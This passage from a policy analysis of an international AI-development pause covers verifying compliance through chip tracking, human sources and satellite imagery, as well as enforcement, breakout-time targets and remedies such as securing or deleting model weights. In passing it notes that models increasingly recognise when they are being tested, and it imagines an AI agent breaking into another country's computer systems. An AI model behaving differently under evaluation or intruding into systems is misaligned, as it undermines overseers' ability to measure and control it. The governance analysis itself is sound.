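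Better algorithms therefore shorten a violator's work and let it use a site that is harder to find. But if governments track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow, and inspectors need to search only for chips that existed when the agreement began. They would have a good start, because Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's leading AI chips to the companies that own them, though this doesn't always show where the chips are.

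Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records can help reveal an undeclared one. Satellite or aerial images can then show inspectors which sites to visit. IFP expects intelligence agencies to play a large part, since checks on declared data centres are of little use if the other country may have large undeclared ones. The technology for those checks is also immature, and by IFP's account barely 50 people in the world work on it.

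### Fewer people who could give a project away

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources, including spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible within a year. These are among the few methods governments could use as soon as they signed a treaty.

A stolen model that replaces most of a project's staff weakens these methods, along with lie detection, stings and leaders' orders, because they all depend on people who know about the project or might join it. Suppose each insider has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the project in any year. With 500 insiders, the chance that at least one does so within a year is over 99 per cent. With 20, the chance is about 18 per cent within a year and only 55 per cent within four years.

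The 1 per cent figure is invented, and some insiders matter more than others. A project would still need people to obtain chips, build the data centre and keep it running, and officials to approve the money. Some of them might not know what the site was for, so they would have less to report. Inspections, supply records and intercepted communications would still work, but inspectors would have fewer tips about where to look.

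A company that notices someone copying its weights can warn its government before the stolen model has done any research. Intelligence agencies would then know which country to watch, though not where the model was running. The theft wouldn't prove that the country intended to break the agreement, since countries also steal models to study or sell them. Good monitoring of access to the weights is therefore valuable even where it can't stop a state from taking them.

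### After a discovery

Gan assumes that every discovery of a violation is correct and public. In practice, the accused government would deny the charge, and the others would need time to check the evidence. In Gan's example, each month of delay makes the agreement unsustainable about four months earlier. But a government that acts too soon might restart its research over a false alarm and end the agreement by mistake.

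The United States and China have few procedures for handling such an accusation. Their planned incident channel might cover events such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist who spoke to VOA, said that both governments would first need to make companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on which ones to share with each other. A government could also use the channel to ask about a suspected data centre, but the other side would have no duty to answer because no agreement yet limits AI development.

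Even a government with proof of a violation might lack a good response. Finke finds two approaches to enforcement in the literature on AI agreements. One relies on the usual penalties for breaking a treaty, such as sanctions or a referral to the UN Security Council. The other gives signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Without such keys, a violator that expected to build superintelligence within months might not be deterred by sanctions that take years to have an effect. North Korea has built nuclear weapons even though the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

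In Gan's model, the leader answers a violation by resuming the race, and this threat deters the follower only if the leader would carry it out. A government that signed because it thought racing would be catastrophic may well not. When Gan uses the higher risks from the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be credible, but at the original monitoring cost the agreement can last only until month 10.4.

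The other parties could stop the violation without racing if they targeted the covert project itself. They would have to know where the chips were and be willing to shut them down by force if the violator refused. Evidence that a covert project exists may be enough to justify sanctions but not to stop the project.

### How much breakout time to aim for

One proposal for an AI pause, modelled on the Iran deal, sets a minimum estimated breakout time of two to three years. Breakout time here means how long it would take to get from the best permitted AI to AI that can improve itself without people or help someone carry out a biological attack. Governments may need about a year to react, and the estimate could easily be wrong. If the true breakout time were a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still leave a year, while a one-year target would leave only four months.

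Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much the extra time would help. With the most monitoring that both countries in the main example would pay for, inspectors would have about a 49 per cent chance of finding a covert project within one year, 74 per cent within two and 86 per cent within three. Reaching a 90 per cent chance would take about 41 months. None of these figures includes time to respond, so even three years is hardly excessive.

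A threefold margin for error may also be too small, since the worked estimate ranged from about one to 30 years depending on a single disputed number. Negotiators can't measure the starting point well either, because no test yet reliably establishes the upper limit of a model's abilities. A test shows what the model achieved with particular tools and instructions, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a permitted model has research abilities that the tests missed, the breakout time is shorter than negotiators think, and they may find out only after the model has been stolen.

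### What could lengthen the breakout time

Governments could lengthen the breakout time in at least five ways.

| Remedy | Effect on breakout time | Main costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign before models can automate research | Leaves the best permitted model further from the forbidden capability and keeps human experts necessary | Governments must give up benefits before they are sure of the danger |
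| Limit permitted models' research ability | A stolen model provides less research labour | Models lose useful coding skills, and tests can't prove that the limit works |
| Secure the weights | A violator has to use its own model or an open-weight one | Expensive facilities; no help against copies already taken |
| Lower chip holdings | Slows experiments, running the model and the final training run | Fewer chips for permitted uses; inspectors must still find the hidden ones |
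| Delete the strongest models | Moves the starting point back, at most to the best open-weight model | Users lose the models, and a secret copy may survive |

Signing the treaty early does the most to keep violations detectable, because a covert project would still have to recruit human experts. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project also favours signing early. But evidence of the danger will probably be strongest when research is already largely automated, so governments that wait for that evidence would lose much of the benefit.

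A limit on a model's research ability has to hold up when someone may try to retrain the model. Scher considers filtering the training data, training a model to lose particular skills, and training it to refuse research tasks. All three methods have serious robustness problems. Because inspectors can't rule out hidden abilities, Scher suggests that a list of approved models would be safer than a list of banned ones. But an approved list would apply only to monitored chips, and a thief would run the stolen model on unmonitored ones.

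Better security looks cheap compared with the chips for a covert project. IFP cites RAND's estimates that a data centre meant to protect weights from the most capable attackers would cost $37–50 million for a small demonstration site and $277–345 million for a full-sized one. Half a million H100s, the size of Plan A's covert project, would cost about $22 billion. However, companies that serve models to the public would need many secure sites. A violator could also use an open-weight model instead of stealing a closed one, so security protects only the lead that the best closed model has over open-weight ones.

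How much lower chip holdings would help depends on the same disputed number as the worked estimate, in which finding nine-tenths of the hidden chips made breakout anywhere from 10 per cent to ten times slower. A cut in declared chips would also leave fewer for a country to seize if it broke the treaty openly. Even stopping the growth in chips would help, because that growth shortens the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model. This would sacrifice less than dismantling data centres that people already use, but users would lose whatever the additional chips could have done for them.

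Deleting models would set a violator back by those models' lead over open-weight ones, estimated at roughly four to eight months. A covert project working at a tenth of the old frontier's pace might need about five years to make up six months of progress, or less if it already knew the methods. For this reason, the advocate of the two-to-three-year target leans towards deleting the strongest models of September 2026. But weights are easy to copy, and no inspector could be certain every copy was gone. If one country had already stolen a model when the others deleted theirs, only that country would still have it.
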